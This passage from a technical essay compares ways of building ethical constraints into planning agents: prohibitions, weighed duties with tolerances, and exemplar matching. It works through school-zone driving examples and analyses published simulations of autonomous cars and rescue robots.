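| 0.5 | A with probability 1/3, otherwise B | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 |

At a tolerance of 0.1, the driver can take route B with probability 0.4, since $0.4\times0.25=0.1$, and route C otherwise. The expected loss is $0.4\times4+0.6\times12=8.8$ minutes. The dual gives the same answer. With a charge of 32 minutes per unit, routes B and C both score 8.8 and route A scores 28.8, so the minimum is 8.8.

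The curve falls by 8 minutes between tolerances of 0 and 0.25, a shadow price of 32 minutes per unit. It falls by only 4 minutes between 0.25 and 1, a shadow price of about 5.3. A town that wants to reduce entries with the least added time should therefore start by moving drivers from A to B, because moving them from B to C adds six times as many minutes per entry avoided.

The tolerance also removes the jumps in loss that made prohibitions and thresholds sensitive to small changes in probability. With a tolerance of 0.1 on the expected total, the driver loses just under 4 minutes if route B has a 0.099 chance of entry and 4.08 minutes if the chance is 0.101. Under a threshold on each action, the same change made the loss jump to 12 minutes. An engineer who records a one-in-ten-thousand diversion as impossible now changes the reported loss by a fraction of a second. The jump remains if the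 tolerance is exactly zero.

### Drawing lots

The smooth curve depends on letting the planner randomise, but the planner never has to randomise much. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ limits there is an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a policy with one action per state. With a single cap, the car therefore needs to choose randomly between two actions in at most one state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that $K$ limits on long-run averages never require randomising in more than $K$ states. The car in Svegliato and colleagues' city-driving simulations fits this pattern. With the tolerance at 9, it chooses randomly between normal and high speed on its first road when pedestrian traffic is light, and does not randomise after that.

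Taking the action with the largest occupancy in each state avoids randomising, but it can break the limit or lose time. Svegliato and colleagues give this as one way to read off a policy, alongside using the probabilities. At a tolerance of 0.2, the best policy takes route B with probability 0.8, so B is the most frequent action, but a driver who always takes B has an expected total of 0.25 and breaks the limit. At 0.1, the most frequent action is C, which is permitted but loses the 3.2 minutes that randomising would have saved.

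A car that draws lots to decide whether to risk passing a school also raises a moral worry. Once the draw selects route B, the expected penalty of that trip is 0.25, well above the tolerance of 0.1, so the car meets the limit only before the draw. A timetable that sent the car along B on two working days out of five would have the same average penalty without a lottery, but it would meet the limit only if the limit applied to the whole week.

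In longer tasks, a car may return to the same state many times and choose its action at random each time. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* describes a simpler optimal policy that stops randomising after some step. The number of limits also bounds the number of extra actions in this policy.

### A cap compared with a fixed weight

Engineers could drop the tolerance and put a fixed weight $w$ on each entry instead. The driver would then minimise minutes plus $w$ times expected entries:

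$$\text{A: }10+w,\qquad \text{B: }14+0.25w,\qquad \text{C: }22.$$

Route A is best when $w$ is below about 5.3 minutes per entry, B when it is between 5.3 and 32, and C when it is above 32. These switching points are the two shadow prices. Above 32, the route and the 12-minute loss are the same as under the prohibition.

In a fixed model, caps and weights are nearly interchangeable. A weight selects a corner of the loss curve, while a cap can also select the points between corners. A weight reaches those points only at a switching value, where the planner is indifferent between two routes and something else has to break the tie.

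The difference is greater for a planner that is not allowed to randomise. Suppose a route E also took 20 minutes and had 0.1 expected entries. A planner with a tolerance of 0.1 would take it and lose 10 minutes instead of 12. A planner using a fixed weight would never choose E, because E beats C only when the weight is below 20 and beats B only when the weight is above 40.

A weight and a tolerance differ more when the roads change. Suppose the engineer chooses a weight of 40, which is enough to keep the car out of the school zone, and then roadworks close route C. Avoiding the zone now means taking route D, at 30 minutes, while route B scores $14+0.25\times40=24$. The car goes back to route B and enters the zone on one trip in four, although nobody has changed its ethical settings. Only a weight above 64 would have prevented this. A tolerance of zero would have sent the car along D, with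 a loss of 20 minutes. A weight fixes the rate of exchange between neglect and time, so the amount of neglect can change with the roads. A cap keeps the expected neglect within the limit, and the loss varies instead.

Svegliato and colleagues object to the hidden exchange rate in blended rewards. A cap has an exchange rate too, since every binding tolerance has a shadow price, but the cap makes it visible. The solver outputs the marginal rate, 32 minutes per entry avoided, and the developers can decide whether that is absurd before the car is driven. They could calculate the same figure for a weighted reward, but only if they thought to do so.

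### Finding the smallest sufficient weight

Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, developed a method with colleagues for choosing a weight large enough to guarantee ethical behaviour. They call it *ethical embedding*, because it builds the ethical requirement into the rewards from which an agent learns. The agent has an individual reward $R_0$ for its task, a normative reward $R_N$ that is negative when it violates a norm, and an evaluative reward $R_E$ that is positive when it does something praiseworthy. A policy counts as ethical if it achieves the highest possible total of both moral rewards. The aim is to find a weight $w_e$ such that every policy that maximises

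$$R_0+w_e\,(R_N+R_E)$$

is ethical, and does as well on the task as any ethical policy can.

If an ethical policy exists, some weight on the moral total makes it better than every unethical policy. Each unethical policy has a lower moral total, so a large enough weight makes it worse than an ethical one. A finite model has finitely many policies with one definite action per state, so the designer can choose a weight large enough for all of them. The algorithm first computes the policies that are best for at least one weight. It then identifies the ethical ones and solves a set of inequalities to find the weights at which they score higher than the rest.

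Rodríguez Soto illustrates this with an agent whose path is blocked by rubbish. It can push the rubbish at another agent, move it without hitting anyone, or take it to a bin.

| Policy | Task value | Normative total | Evaluative total | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push it at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Move it without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
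| Take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Any weight above 0.7 makes the agent tidy up, which loses 4.08, or 87% of the amoral optimum's task value. The weights at which the agent's behavior switches are again shadow prices, where tolerance is the permitted shortfall from the best moral total. The smallest sufficient weight is the steepness of the curve at its left end, which is 0.7 here and 32 in the school example.

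Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, compared a weighted reward with a strict ranking that puts ethics first. Her agent played a version of Pac-Man in which a set of norms, checked by a theorem prover, prohibited eating ghosts even though eating them scores points. Both methods led to the same optimal policy, and the size of the punishment for each violation made no difference. This fits the theory, since halving the punishment doubles the weight needed to produce the same policy.

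The smallest sufficient weight depends on which states it has to cover. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, applied the algorithm to a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. The robot can push people off the bridge by colliding with them, and it ought to rescue people who fall into the water. A weight of 0.53 was enough if the robot always started at the same point, but ethical behaviour from every state required a weight of 3.56, almost seven times as high. The state that required the highest weight was one in which the robot was about to deliver its package but had to turn back to rescue drowning people. A single state can therefore determine the weight for the whole model, as it can the price of morality.

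Dargasz trained the agent with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the minimum of 3.56. In 1,000 test episodes, the agent still made every delivery, pushed nobody off the bridge and carried out a rescue in all 874 episodes in which somebody fell in. Probably only a few states need a weight as high as the minimum.

Even the smallest sufficient weight gives ethics strict priority. Dargasz illustrates this with a second layout, in which a person is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. A slightly longer route to that person would let the robot deliver its package on the way. The trained robot takes the shorter route, and if it starts next to the delivery point, it walks around that point, probably because a delivery would end the episode before the rescue. Dargasz thinks the short detour would probably be morally permissible. A tolerance could allow the detour by giving each step of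 waiting a small penalty and permitting a few of these penalties. Lowering the weight might also allow the detour, but it would remove the guarantee.

### Ross without the numbers

Ross himself did not think that duties have numerical weights, though he did use numbers for good outcomes in an example. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, he thought one should keep the promise, but a much larger difference could outweigh it. He never gave a figure for how much larger. On his view, no general rule settles such conflicts, and people have to judge each case.

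The formula can easily accommodate part of this difference. The penalty $\phi(\delta,s)$ depends on the state as well as the duty, so a developer can set a higher penalty for carelessness beside a playground than on an empty road. With enough states, the table of penalties could record a separate judgement for every situation. But somebody has to make all those judgements beforehand. The formula only stores and adds them up, so it doesn't help with the judging, which for Ross was the hard part.

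One could instead rank the duties without assigning them numbers. Dargasz does this with philosopher John Horty's framework, in which each reason is a rule that supports an obligation and higher-ranked rules defeat lower-ranked ones. Her reason-based robot learned to rank rescuing people above not pushing them. In 1,000 episodes, it faced a conflict between these duties 44 times, and each time it pushed someone off the bridge on the way to the rescue. The robot trained with a weighted reward waited one step for the person to move on and still made the rescue. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the weighted robot had learned the exact timing of its environment, including when people would fall in.

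The ranking also did not depend on probabilities. Dargasz placed the robot in the same conflict 1,000 times, with an even chance that a collision would push the other person in. When the drowning person had a 10% chance of dying at each step, the robot arrived in time 761 times and pushed someone in 456 times. At 30%, it arrived in time only 413 times and pushed someone in 450 times. The case for rushing was much weaker, but the robot rushed just as before. Dargasz defends the ranking by arguing that the people who taught it did not know these probabilities. That seems right, but a planner usually has probabilities, and the best argument for the numbers, even if they are rough, is that using probabilities requires some idea of how much worse one neglect is than another.

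A more awkward departure from Ross concerns what a duty can give way to. For him, a duty gives way only to another duty. The planner instead trades duties against the task, and its tolerance lets the car neglect a duty just to arrive sooner. If getting to the office quickly isn't itself a duty, Ross would presumably not allow any avoidable neglect. In the driving model, the car could avoid all neglect by driving at normal speed in light pedestrian traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic, so the two duties never conflict there.

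When duties conflict, some neglect is unavoidable. Suppose the driver in the school example has promised to bring a colleague to work within 20 minutes, with a penalty of 0.5 for being late. Routes A and B always arrive in time, while C and D are always late. The expected total penalties are now 1 for A, 0.25 for B, and 0.5 for C and D. No route meets a tolerance below 0.25. At 0.25, the driver takes route B and loses 4 minutes. A planner closer to Ross would set the tolerance at this minimum, so that the driver neglects duties only as far as they conflict. Any higher tolerance serves only the task, and a tolerance of 1 would let the driver take route A.

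Weighed duties seem best understood as a model of trade-offs that uses Ross's list of duties. The loss curve holds for any requirement that adds up expected penalties and limits the total, whatever the requirement is called.

### One allowance for several duties

All the duties share a single tolerance, so a car that follows one duty more closely can violate another more. Suppose the tolerance is 3, crawling along an empty road has a penalty of 1, and speeding past pedestrians has a penalty of 3. A car that crawls three times has used up the tolerance, but one that never crawls can speed past pedestrians once and stay within it. Being considerate to other motorists therefore allows the car to put pedestrians at risk.

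An optimising planner makes this worse, because it uses the tolerance wherever a unit of penalty saves the most time. In the driving model, that nearly always means driving carelessly. Driving slowly when there are few pedestrians wastes time on all but the shortest roads, so the car has almost no reason to neglect smooth operation and can use practically the whole tolerance for speed. This fits the car's behaviour at a tolerance of 9. On its first road, it neglects careful operation in two ways: it sometimes drives at high speed in light pedestrian traffic, and it drives at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic.

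Raising the penalty for neglecting the graver duty helps, but it doesn't rule out neglect. With a penalty of 10 and a tolerance of 3, the car could no longer neglect that duty with certainty, but it could still do so with probability 0.3.

A better remedy is to give each duty its own limit. Dargasz sketches this for the bridge, with a limit of 0 on pushing people into the water and a limit of 1, or some other small number, on letting them drown. Each limit adds one constraint to the linear program and has its own shadow price, so developers can see which duty is causing the delay. With two limits, the planner may need two extra actions instead of one. The loss is at least as large as under a pooled allowance of the same total size, because any policy that meets the separate limits also meets the pooled one. Svegliato and colleagues allow several moral principles to apply at once, so a developer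 could prohibit the most serious neglects outright and keep a tolerance for the rest.

However, separate limits can make a system unrealizable. If the robot can reach a drowning person only by pushing somebody else in, limits of zero on both pushing and drowning leave it with no permitted policy.

Dargasz also doubts that a limit should govern rescue when the person is stuck but not drowning. The robot ought to rescue the person eventually, but no single moment of delay breaks the duty, so a limit on drownings would let it put off the rescue forever. A penalty for each step of waiting would solve this if the total were undiscounted, because endless waiting would exceed any tolerance. With discounting it might not, since a penalty of 1 per step adds up to only 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and a robot with a tolerance of 10 could leave the person there forever.

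## What follows formally when actions must match an exemplar

Ross thought the hard part was judging each case, and a table of penalties leaves that work to the developers. The planner could instead copy someone who already judges well. Svegliato and colleagues take this idea from virtue ethics, which they summarize as the view that an action's morality depends on whether a virtuous person, acting in character, would perform it in a similar situation. They connect it to learning by demonstration, in which a robot learns from a skilled human operator.

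Their ethical context is a set $\mathcal M$ of *moral trajectories*. Each trajectory $m=\langle s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots,s_\ell\rangle$ lists the states a moral exemplar passed through and the actions they took. A policy $\pi$ passes if

$$\rho_{\mathcal M}(\pi)=\bigwedge_{s\in S}\alpha(s,\pi(s)),\qquad \alpha(s,a)=\exists\,m\in\mathcal M,\ 0\le i<\ell:\ \big(s=m(s_i)\wedge a=m(a_i)\big).$$

In words: in every state, the policy's action must be one that some exemplar took in exactly that state. (The paper lets $i$ run up to $\ell$, but the last state has no action to match.)

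The formula contains no duties, penalties or forbidden places. If the exemplar in the school example has only ever driven route D, the driver must take D too and loses 20 minutes.

### A list of what is allowed

Exemplar matching forbids any action the exemplar did not take, including actions that a list of prohibitions would permit by leaving them out. The driver may not use route C because the exemplar never did, even though nobody has judged that route to be wrong. Route C avoids the school zone just as surely as D and is eight minutes faster.

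The difference matters when the roads change. If the town built its bypass around the zone, a driver under a prohibition could use it immediately, but under exemplar matching the loss would stay at 20 minutes until an exemplar drove the bypass. Matching does give some protection against dangers that nobody thought to list. If children started playing on route C, a driver under a prohibition that covered only the school zone would still go that way.

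Requiring actions to match an exemplar, like prohibiting actions, rules out actions in each state separately. The planner therefore never needs to choose actions at random, and a single policy is optimal from every state where compliance is possible.

### What another demonstration changes

Adding an exemplar trajectory never removes a permitted action, so the loss from a given start can only fall or stay the same as the set grows. Svegliato and colleagues nevertheless report a rise in loss in their simulated city. The results for the school example follow.

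| Routes the exemplar has driven | Planner's choice | Minutes lost | Expected entries into the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | D | 20 | 0 |
| C and D | C | 12 | 0 |
| B and D | B | 4 | 0.25 |
| A and D | A | 0 | 1 |

A demonstration of C saves eight minutes without making the car's behavior morally worse. A demonstration of B saves sixteen, but the car then enters the zone on one trip in four. The loss falls in both cases, so we can't tell from the fall alone whether the planner has learned a better way to behave well or is now allowed to behave worse.

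The rule also does not depend on how often the exemplar took an action. Suppose the exemplar takes D on nine days out of ten and B on the tenth, averaging 0.025 entries per trip. The planner takes B every day and averages 0.25, ten times as many. The exemplar may have taken B only when a passenger was ill, but the planner cannot make that distinction unless the model's states include the passenger's health. When more careful actions take longer, the planner will choose the least careful action that any exemplar has ever taken in that state.

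The planner can also combine parts of different trips. For example, a longer drive might go past two schools with a junction between them. One exemplar passes the first school and detours around the second, while another detours around the first and passes the second. Because both go through the junction, the planner can follow the first exemplar up to it and the second exemplar after it, passing both schools, which neither exemplar did. A developer could prevent this by recording in the state whether the car has already passed a school, but more detailed states make exact matches rarer.

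### Situations nobody recorded

Suppose the driver now starts from a depot across town, where nobody has recorded an exemplar. No policy passes, even if a straight road leads from the depot to the office without going near a school. This failure shows only that the recordings are incomplete, so it is not the useful kind that Nashed and colleagues welcome.

The formula, read literally, requires a demonstration in every state of the model. A trajectory with $\ell$ actions covers at most $\ell$ states. In the largest lane-merging model of Nashed and colleagues, each car has over 1,700 states, so covering them would take more than 85 trajectories of 20 steps, even if none overlapped. More trips would not solve the problem, because there are states that a good driver never enters, and recordings of a better driver will leave out more of them. If exemplars don't speed through crowds, for example,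 nobody can record what an exemplar does when already speeding through one.

The occupancy version is more forgiving, because it needs demonstrations only in states that the car might reach. It still needs them for everything that might happen on the way. In the driving model of Svegliato and colleagues, where one road in five is crowded, the recordings for a three-road route must include both light and heavy traffic on each road. If traffic is independent from trip to trip and road to road, the chance that ten trips cover all six cases is

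$$\big(1-0.8^{10}-0.2^{10}\big)^3\approx 0.71.$$

In the other 29% of cases, the planner cannot use the route, although the exemplar has driven it ten times. After twenty trips, the chance of a missing case is still about 3%. Under a prohibition, missing data can instead make a route available, as the unrecorded diversion did.

New demonstrations can raise the price of morality if the maximum covers only states from which some compliant policy exists. If the maximum is 20 minutes and somebody records an exemplar making a trip from the depot that is 45 minutes slower than necessary, the maximum rises to 45 minutes, even though no previously possible trip has become slower.

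### Habits that serve no duty

Any driver must lose at least 12 of the 20 minutes lost on route D to be certain of avoiding the zone. The other eight are lost because the exemplar prefers D to C, perhaps for a reason unrelated to ethics, such as a good bakery on the way.

If the exemplar's recorded actions all satisfy some prohibition, every policy that matches the exemplar satisfies it too, so matching loses at least as much value as the prohibition does. The loss from matching can then be split into the loss from the prohibition and an extra loss due to the exemplar's habits and circumstances. For example, an exemplar who drives a tall van will avoid low bridges, and a small car that copies the van will avoid them too, even though it could fit under them. Minor habits can also add up, since waiting three seconds longer than necessary at each of 40 junctions adds two minutes to a trip.

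Developers could look for these habits by calculating how much each unrecorded action would save and asking the exemplar about the largest savings. Asking whether the exemplar would take route C is quick, and a yes would save eight minutes. The exemplar should say no to route A. Asking seems better than assuming that an unexplained habit is pointless, since the exemplar may know of a blind corner on route C that isn't in the model.

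### The cap on occupancies

For the linear program, Svegliato and colleagues write the exemplar requirement as

$$\mu(s,a)\le[\alpha(s,a)]\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

where the bracket is 1 if an exemplar took action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. This correctly gives every unrecorded action an occupancy of zero. But it also limits every recorded action to an occupancy of 1, which is too low for a discounted program.

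Suppose the school example continues after the car arrives, with $\gamma$ at 0.9. The car drives route D at step 0 and stays at the office from step 1 onward. Driving has an occupancy of 1 and staying has an occupancy of $0.9+0.81+\dots=9$, which add up to the required total of $1/(1-\gamma)=10$. With a cap of 1 on each, the two recorded actions can contribute at most 2 of the required 10, so the program has no solution and even the exemplar's own trip fails the test.

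More generally, a car that arrives at step $n$ and stays has an occupancy of $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$ at the goal. This exceeds 1 if the car arrives before step 22 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, or before step 459 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the recordings contain enough other actions, the capped program may find a solution, but only by making the car arrive late or leave the office after arriving and drive around.

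The cap should be $1/(1-\gamma)$:

$$\mu(s,a)\le\frac{[\alpha(s,a)]}{1-\gamma}.$$

No single occupancy can exceed the total, so this cap never restricts a recorded action. Any smaller cap would fail for some models, because a car that starts at the goal and stays there has an occupancy equal to the total. Nashed and colleagues avoid the problem in their later moral principles by requiring the occupancy of each excluded action to be zero, which places no limit on the other actions. The original cap would also be correct if occupancies added up to 1, but the printed balance constraint does not scale them that way.

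The error may never have affected the published results. In the exemplar-matching route that Svegliato and colleagues show, the car drives along five roads and stops at the office. It turns, changes speed and cruises on each road, so it arrives at about step 15. The printed cap would allow this only if $\gamma$ were below about 0.87, so their software used either a fairly low discount factor or a different form of the constraint.

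A recording must also include at least one step of staying at the office. If it ends on arrival, it contains no action for the office. The model continues after arrival, so the requirement is then unrealizable.

### Judgement and matching

Even with the right cap, many virtue ethicists would not recognise their theory in this rule. All forms of virtue ethics give a central place to virtue and practical wisdom, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics*. Practical wisdom is, roughly, the ability to see what a situation calls for. Elizabeth Anscombe's 1958 article "Modern Moral Philosophy" helped to revive the tradition. It expressed a growing dissatisfaction with theories that, according to the same entry, paid no attention to motives, character or moral discernment. Rosalind Hursthouse (2011), in *Is it impossible to apply the virtues?*, recalls that people associated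 the early revival with an "anti-codifiability" thesis, which opposed the idea that ethical theory should produce a code of universal rules. A table of states and permitted actions is such a code, and a car can follow it without discernment.

This doesn't mean that virtue ethics cannot guide action. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) reports that researchers have used Hursthouse's account of right action to answer the charge that the theory offers no procedure. Svegliato and colleagues begin with a summary close to that account, but their formula leaves much of it out. It replaces what a virtuous person would do with what somebody did. It drops "in character", so a momentary lapse counts as much as a settled habit. It also requires an identical state instead of a "similar" situation, although deciding which situations are similar in the ways that matter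 is a large part of what practical wisdom is for.

Matching looks closer to *exemplarism*, a version of virtue ethics that defines moral concepts by pointing to admirable people. Mabaso (2020), in *Robots are not ethical like people*, proposes it as a framework for building ethical robots, and *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2018) also presents the use of exemplars as ready for mechanisation. In Mabaso's account, though, an agent develops its own moral character by following admirable people, whereas the planner's table stays the same however many trips it makes.

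One could set a weaker standard for virtue. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) argues that a machine can exhibit virtues without emotions or consciousness. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) describes virtues as relatively stable habits that persist when incentives change. Exemplar matching doesn't meet even this standard. Suppose the exemplar has driven both routes B and C, and a traffic jam makes B slower than C. The car takes C and stays out of the school zone. When the jam clears, it goes back to B. The permitted actions haven't changed, but the car chooses among them only by travel time.

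The formal results above depend only on having a list of approved actions. They would be the same if a company filled $\mathcal M$ with trips by its lawyers, so they are better evidence about such lists than about virtue ethics.

### Going beyond the recordings

The simplest generalisation is to accept an action if an exemplar took it in a state within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives the original rule. Raising it can lower the loss from a given start but never increase it, and if the depot is close enough to home, the driver gets a permitted route. But the guarantee then depends on the distance measure, which may treat morally different states as close. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), workers wrote pairs of short scenarios that have nearly the same wording but illustrate different character traits. Similarly, two roads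 could have the same speed limit and traffic and differ only in that one has a playground.

A planner could instead learn to predict what the exemplar would do. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) proposes imitation learning from moral exemplars as a way to align machines with human values. A perfect imitator of the driver who takes D nine days in ten and B on the tenth would lose $0.9\times20+0.1\times4=18.4$ minutes on average, compared with 4 for the matching planner, and would enter the zone only a tenth as often as that planner. It would copy the exemplar's caution, but also the visits to the bakery. At the depot it would always produce an answer, with no guarantee that it is right.

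Ghasemi and Crowley discuss a design that rewards resemblance. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb E[R]-\lambda\,\mathcal L,$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\mathcal L$ is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of a "virtue prior", a policy that represents virtuous behaviour. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much resemblance matters. They describe it as a dial between task competence and moral conformity, and leave measuring that trade-off to future work. For the school example, it is easy to calculate. If the prior always takes D and $\mathcal L$ is the average over the four routes, the best policies are:

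| $\lambda$ | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Chance of D | Minutes lost | Expected entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.76 | 15.5 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.976 | 19.6 | 0.018 |

No finite weight keeps the car out of the zone completely, and none leads it to take C, the only route that would save time harmlessly. The penalty is the same for switching from D to C as for switching from D to A, and A saves more time. At a weight of 100, the driver loses 15.5 minutes and still averages 0.18 entries, while a planner with a tolerance of 0.18 would lose only 6.2 minutes. Nashed and colleagues likewise point out that rewarding an agent for behaving like human exemplars cannot guarantee compliance, because the moral reward is mixed with the task reward.

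Ghasemi and Crowley would restore the guarantee with a separate filter that enforces non-negotiable constraints before any other part of the system chooses an action. If the filter rules out A and B, the car takes C with probability $8/\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is above 8, and always takes C when $\lambda$ is 8 or less. The loss then ranges from 12 minutes to nearly 20, and $\lambda$ controls only how much of the exemplar's habit the car keeps. But the protection comes from the prohibition, and the prior helps only with harms the filter's designers didn't foresee.

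More ambitious designs try to capture the trait behind the exemplar's actions. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) let developers adjust a robot's character to suit its surroundings, and demonstrate this with a simulated elder-care robot. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) describes statistical models in which high-level virtues constrain what an agent learns to do in particular situations. If a planner inferred from the exemplar's trips that the exemplar avoids schools, it could take route C, lose only 12 minutes, and apply the same trait at the depot. If it inferred that the exemplar likes bakeries, it would keep taking D and might drive past a different school to reach a different bakery. Trips along D fit both explanations. To tell them apart, the developers would need to see the exemplar choose between a road that has both a bakery and a school and a road that has neither.

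## Simulations of city driving that compare the three forms

Svegliato and colleagues simulated a car making the same trips in one city under a prohibition, weighed duties, exemplar matching and no ethical requirement. The results provide a check on the formal predictions, but they are limited evidence about the forms themselves because each form was also paired with a different definition of bad driving.

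### The city and the requirements

The map links places such as a home, an office, a school and a college by city streets, county roads and highways, with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph respectively. At each place, the car turns onto a road, which takes 5 seconds. It then observes the pedestrian traffic, which is heavy with probability 0.2 and otherwise light, and chooses normal speed (the limit), low speed (10 mph below it) or high speed (10 mph above it). Accelerating takes 2 seconds for every 10 mph, and cruising takes the length of the road divided by the speed. Waiting anywhere except at the destination takes 120 seconds. Each of the three tasks is a trip across this city.

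The narrower version of the prohibition forbids high speed, which Svegliato and colleagues call hazardous. The wider version also forbids normal speed in heavy traffic, which they call inconsiderate. The weighed duties are smooth operation and careful operation, with a tolerance of 3, 6 or 9. The exemplars are either "cautious" drivers alone or both cautious drivers and "proactive" ones, who avoid highways and crowded places such as the school and the college.

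| Requirement | High speed | Normal speed in heavy traffic | Low speed in light traffic | Highways and crowded places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower prohibition | forbidden | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Wider prohibition | forbidden | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Weighed duties | penalised | penalised | penalised | allowed |
| Cautious exemplars | no example | no example | no example | examples exist |
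| Cautious and proactive exemplars | no example | no example | no example | avoided in the results |

### What slowing down costs per mile

Driving at a speed limit of $v$ mph instead of 10 mph above it increases the time per mile by a fraction $10/v$. This increase is 40% on a city street and 13% on a highway. The last column below gives the average increase for a car that drives at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic.

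| Road | Seconds per mile at high speed | At normal speed | At low speed | Extra time at normal speed | Extra time when also slowing for crowds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 103 | 144 | 240 | 40% | 59% |
| County road | 65 | 80 | 103 | 22% | 29% |
| Highway | 42 | 48 | 55 | 13% | 17% |

A ban on high speed adds 41 seconds to each mile driven on city streets and 6 seconds to each mile driven on highways. This difference comes from the arithmetic of speed and time, not from the ethical requirement, so the same rule would produce a higher loss in a town with more city streets.

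Turning and accelerating reduce these percentages. The turn takes 5 seconds at any speed, and a slower car spends less time accelerating. On half a mile of city street, a car that starts from rest needs 63 seconds at high speed and 82 at normal speed, an increase of 29% instead of 40%. On a highway shorter than about a third of a mile, accelerating to the higher speed takes more time than it saves.

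### The reported losses

The table gives the losses that Svegliato and colleagues report, as percentages of the value of the amoral optimum.

| Requirement | Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prohibition | narrower | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Prohibition | wider | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Weighed duties | tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Weighed duties | tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
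| Weighed duties | tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplar matching | cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Exemplar matching | cautious and proactive | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Rewards in this model are negative travel times, so a 20% loss means the trip takes about a fifth longer, ignoring discounting. The paper calls each figure a "price of morality" but doesn't specify which state's value is the denominator. The calculations below treat the figures as losses measured from the start of the trip.

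The losses under the two prohibitions lie within the ranges in the per-mile table. Under the narrower prohibition, a trip could lose from 13% on highways to 40% on city streets, or less if the roads are short. The reported figures are all near the lower end. The paper's text gives no road lengths, so readers can't work out how much each kind of road contributed to each loss.

### One way of driving, reported twice

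The wider prohibition and the cautious exemplars have the same losses on all three tasks, to two decimal places, because both make the car drive the same way. In heavy traffic, both allow only low speed. In light traffic, the cautious exemplars always drive at normal speed. The prohibition also permits low speed there, but the planner has no reason to choose it. In both cases, the planner then takes the fastest route at these speeds.

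Virtue ethics and divine command theory therefore lose the same amount of value here, but this is not evidence that they generally do. Svegliato and colleagues chose the exemplars' behavior and the forbidden states, and both choices happened to permit the same best policy. If the exemplars had driven at low speed everywhere, the measured loss under exemplar matching would have been far larger. The identical results are still a useful check on the software, since two different constraints in the linear program led to the same answer.

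Svegliato and colleagues did not test a tolerance of zero, but it would presumably have given these same figures a third time, because only the cautious driving neglects neither duty. This inference adds a point to the loss curve.

### How the loss falls with the tolerance

The reported losses fit the convex curve that the formal argument predicts. The table gives the percentage points saved per unit of tolerance, with the first column based on the inferred loss at zero.

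| Task | From 0 to 3 | From 3 to 6 | From 6 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The rates fall along every row, as convexity requires. On tasks 1 and 2, the last two rates are so close that the curve is nearly straight between 3 and 9, but they differ by more than rounding could explain. Any correct solver should return a convex curve for this kind of problem, so the agreement confirms the calculation, not a fact about ethics or traffic. The agreement is still slightly informative beyond that, because convexity is guaranteed only for the loss from the start, while the paper's figures are nominally maxima over states.

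Convexity also gives a rough idea of how much neglect the amoral car commits. Beyond a tolerance of 9, the loss can't fall faster than it did between 6 and 9, so it can't reach zero before a tolerance of about 15 on task 1, 14 on task 2 and 32 on task 3. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 9 removes about two thirds of the loss on tasks 1 and 2 but only one third on task 3, probably because the amoral car commits more neglect on that task.

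In the study's example trip, the fastest route from home to the office follows Gray Street, Service Road and Sunrise Highway, which, judging by their names, are a city street, a county road and a highway. With a tolerance of 9, the car neglects its duties only on Gray Street. This fits the per-mile figures. The study's penalties vary with pedestrian traffic, and if they don't also depend on the kind of road, speeding on a city street uses as much tolerance as speeding the same distance on a highway but saves seven times as much time. The tolerance therefore tends to concentrate careless driving on city streets, and a developer who disliked this would have to raise the penalties there.

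### When weighed duties cost more than a prohibition

At a tolerance of 3, weighed duties lose more value than the narrower prohibition on every task, by 1.5, 1.2 and 4.2 percentage points, even though they allow some neglect and the prohibition allows none. On task 3, they lose more value even at a tolerance of 6.

This doesn't contradict the formal results. The narrower prohibition lets the car drive at normal speed through heavy traffic without limit, while the duty of careful operation adds a penalty each time. The car under weighed duties has some slack, but it has to use it on actions that the prohibition doesn't penalize.

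The wider prohibition is a better comparison because it forbids exactly the driving that neglects careful operation. Weighed duties lose less than the wider prohibition at every tolerance and on every task. This was inevitable because the best policy under the wider prohibition neglects neither duty. Weighed duties would therefore allow that policy at any tolerance, and the planner would only replace it with a better one.

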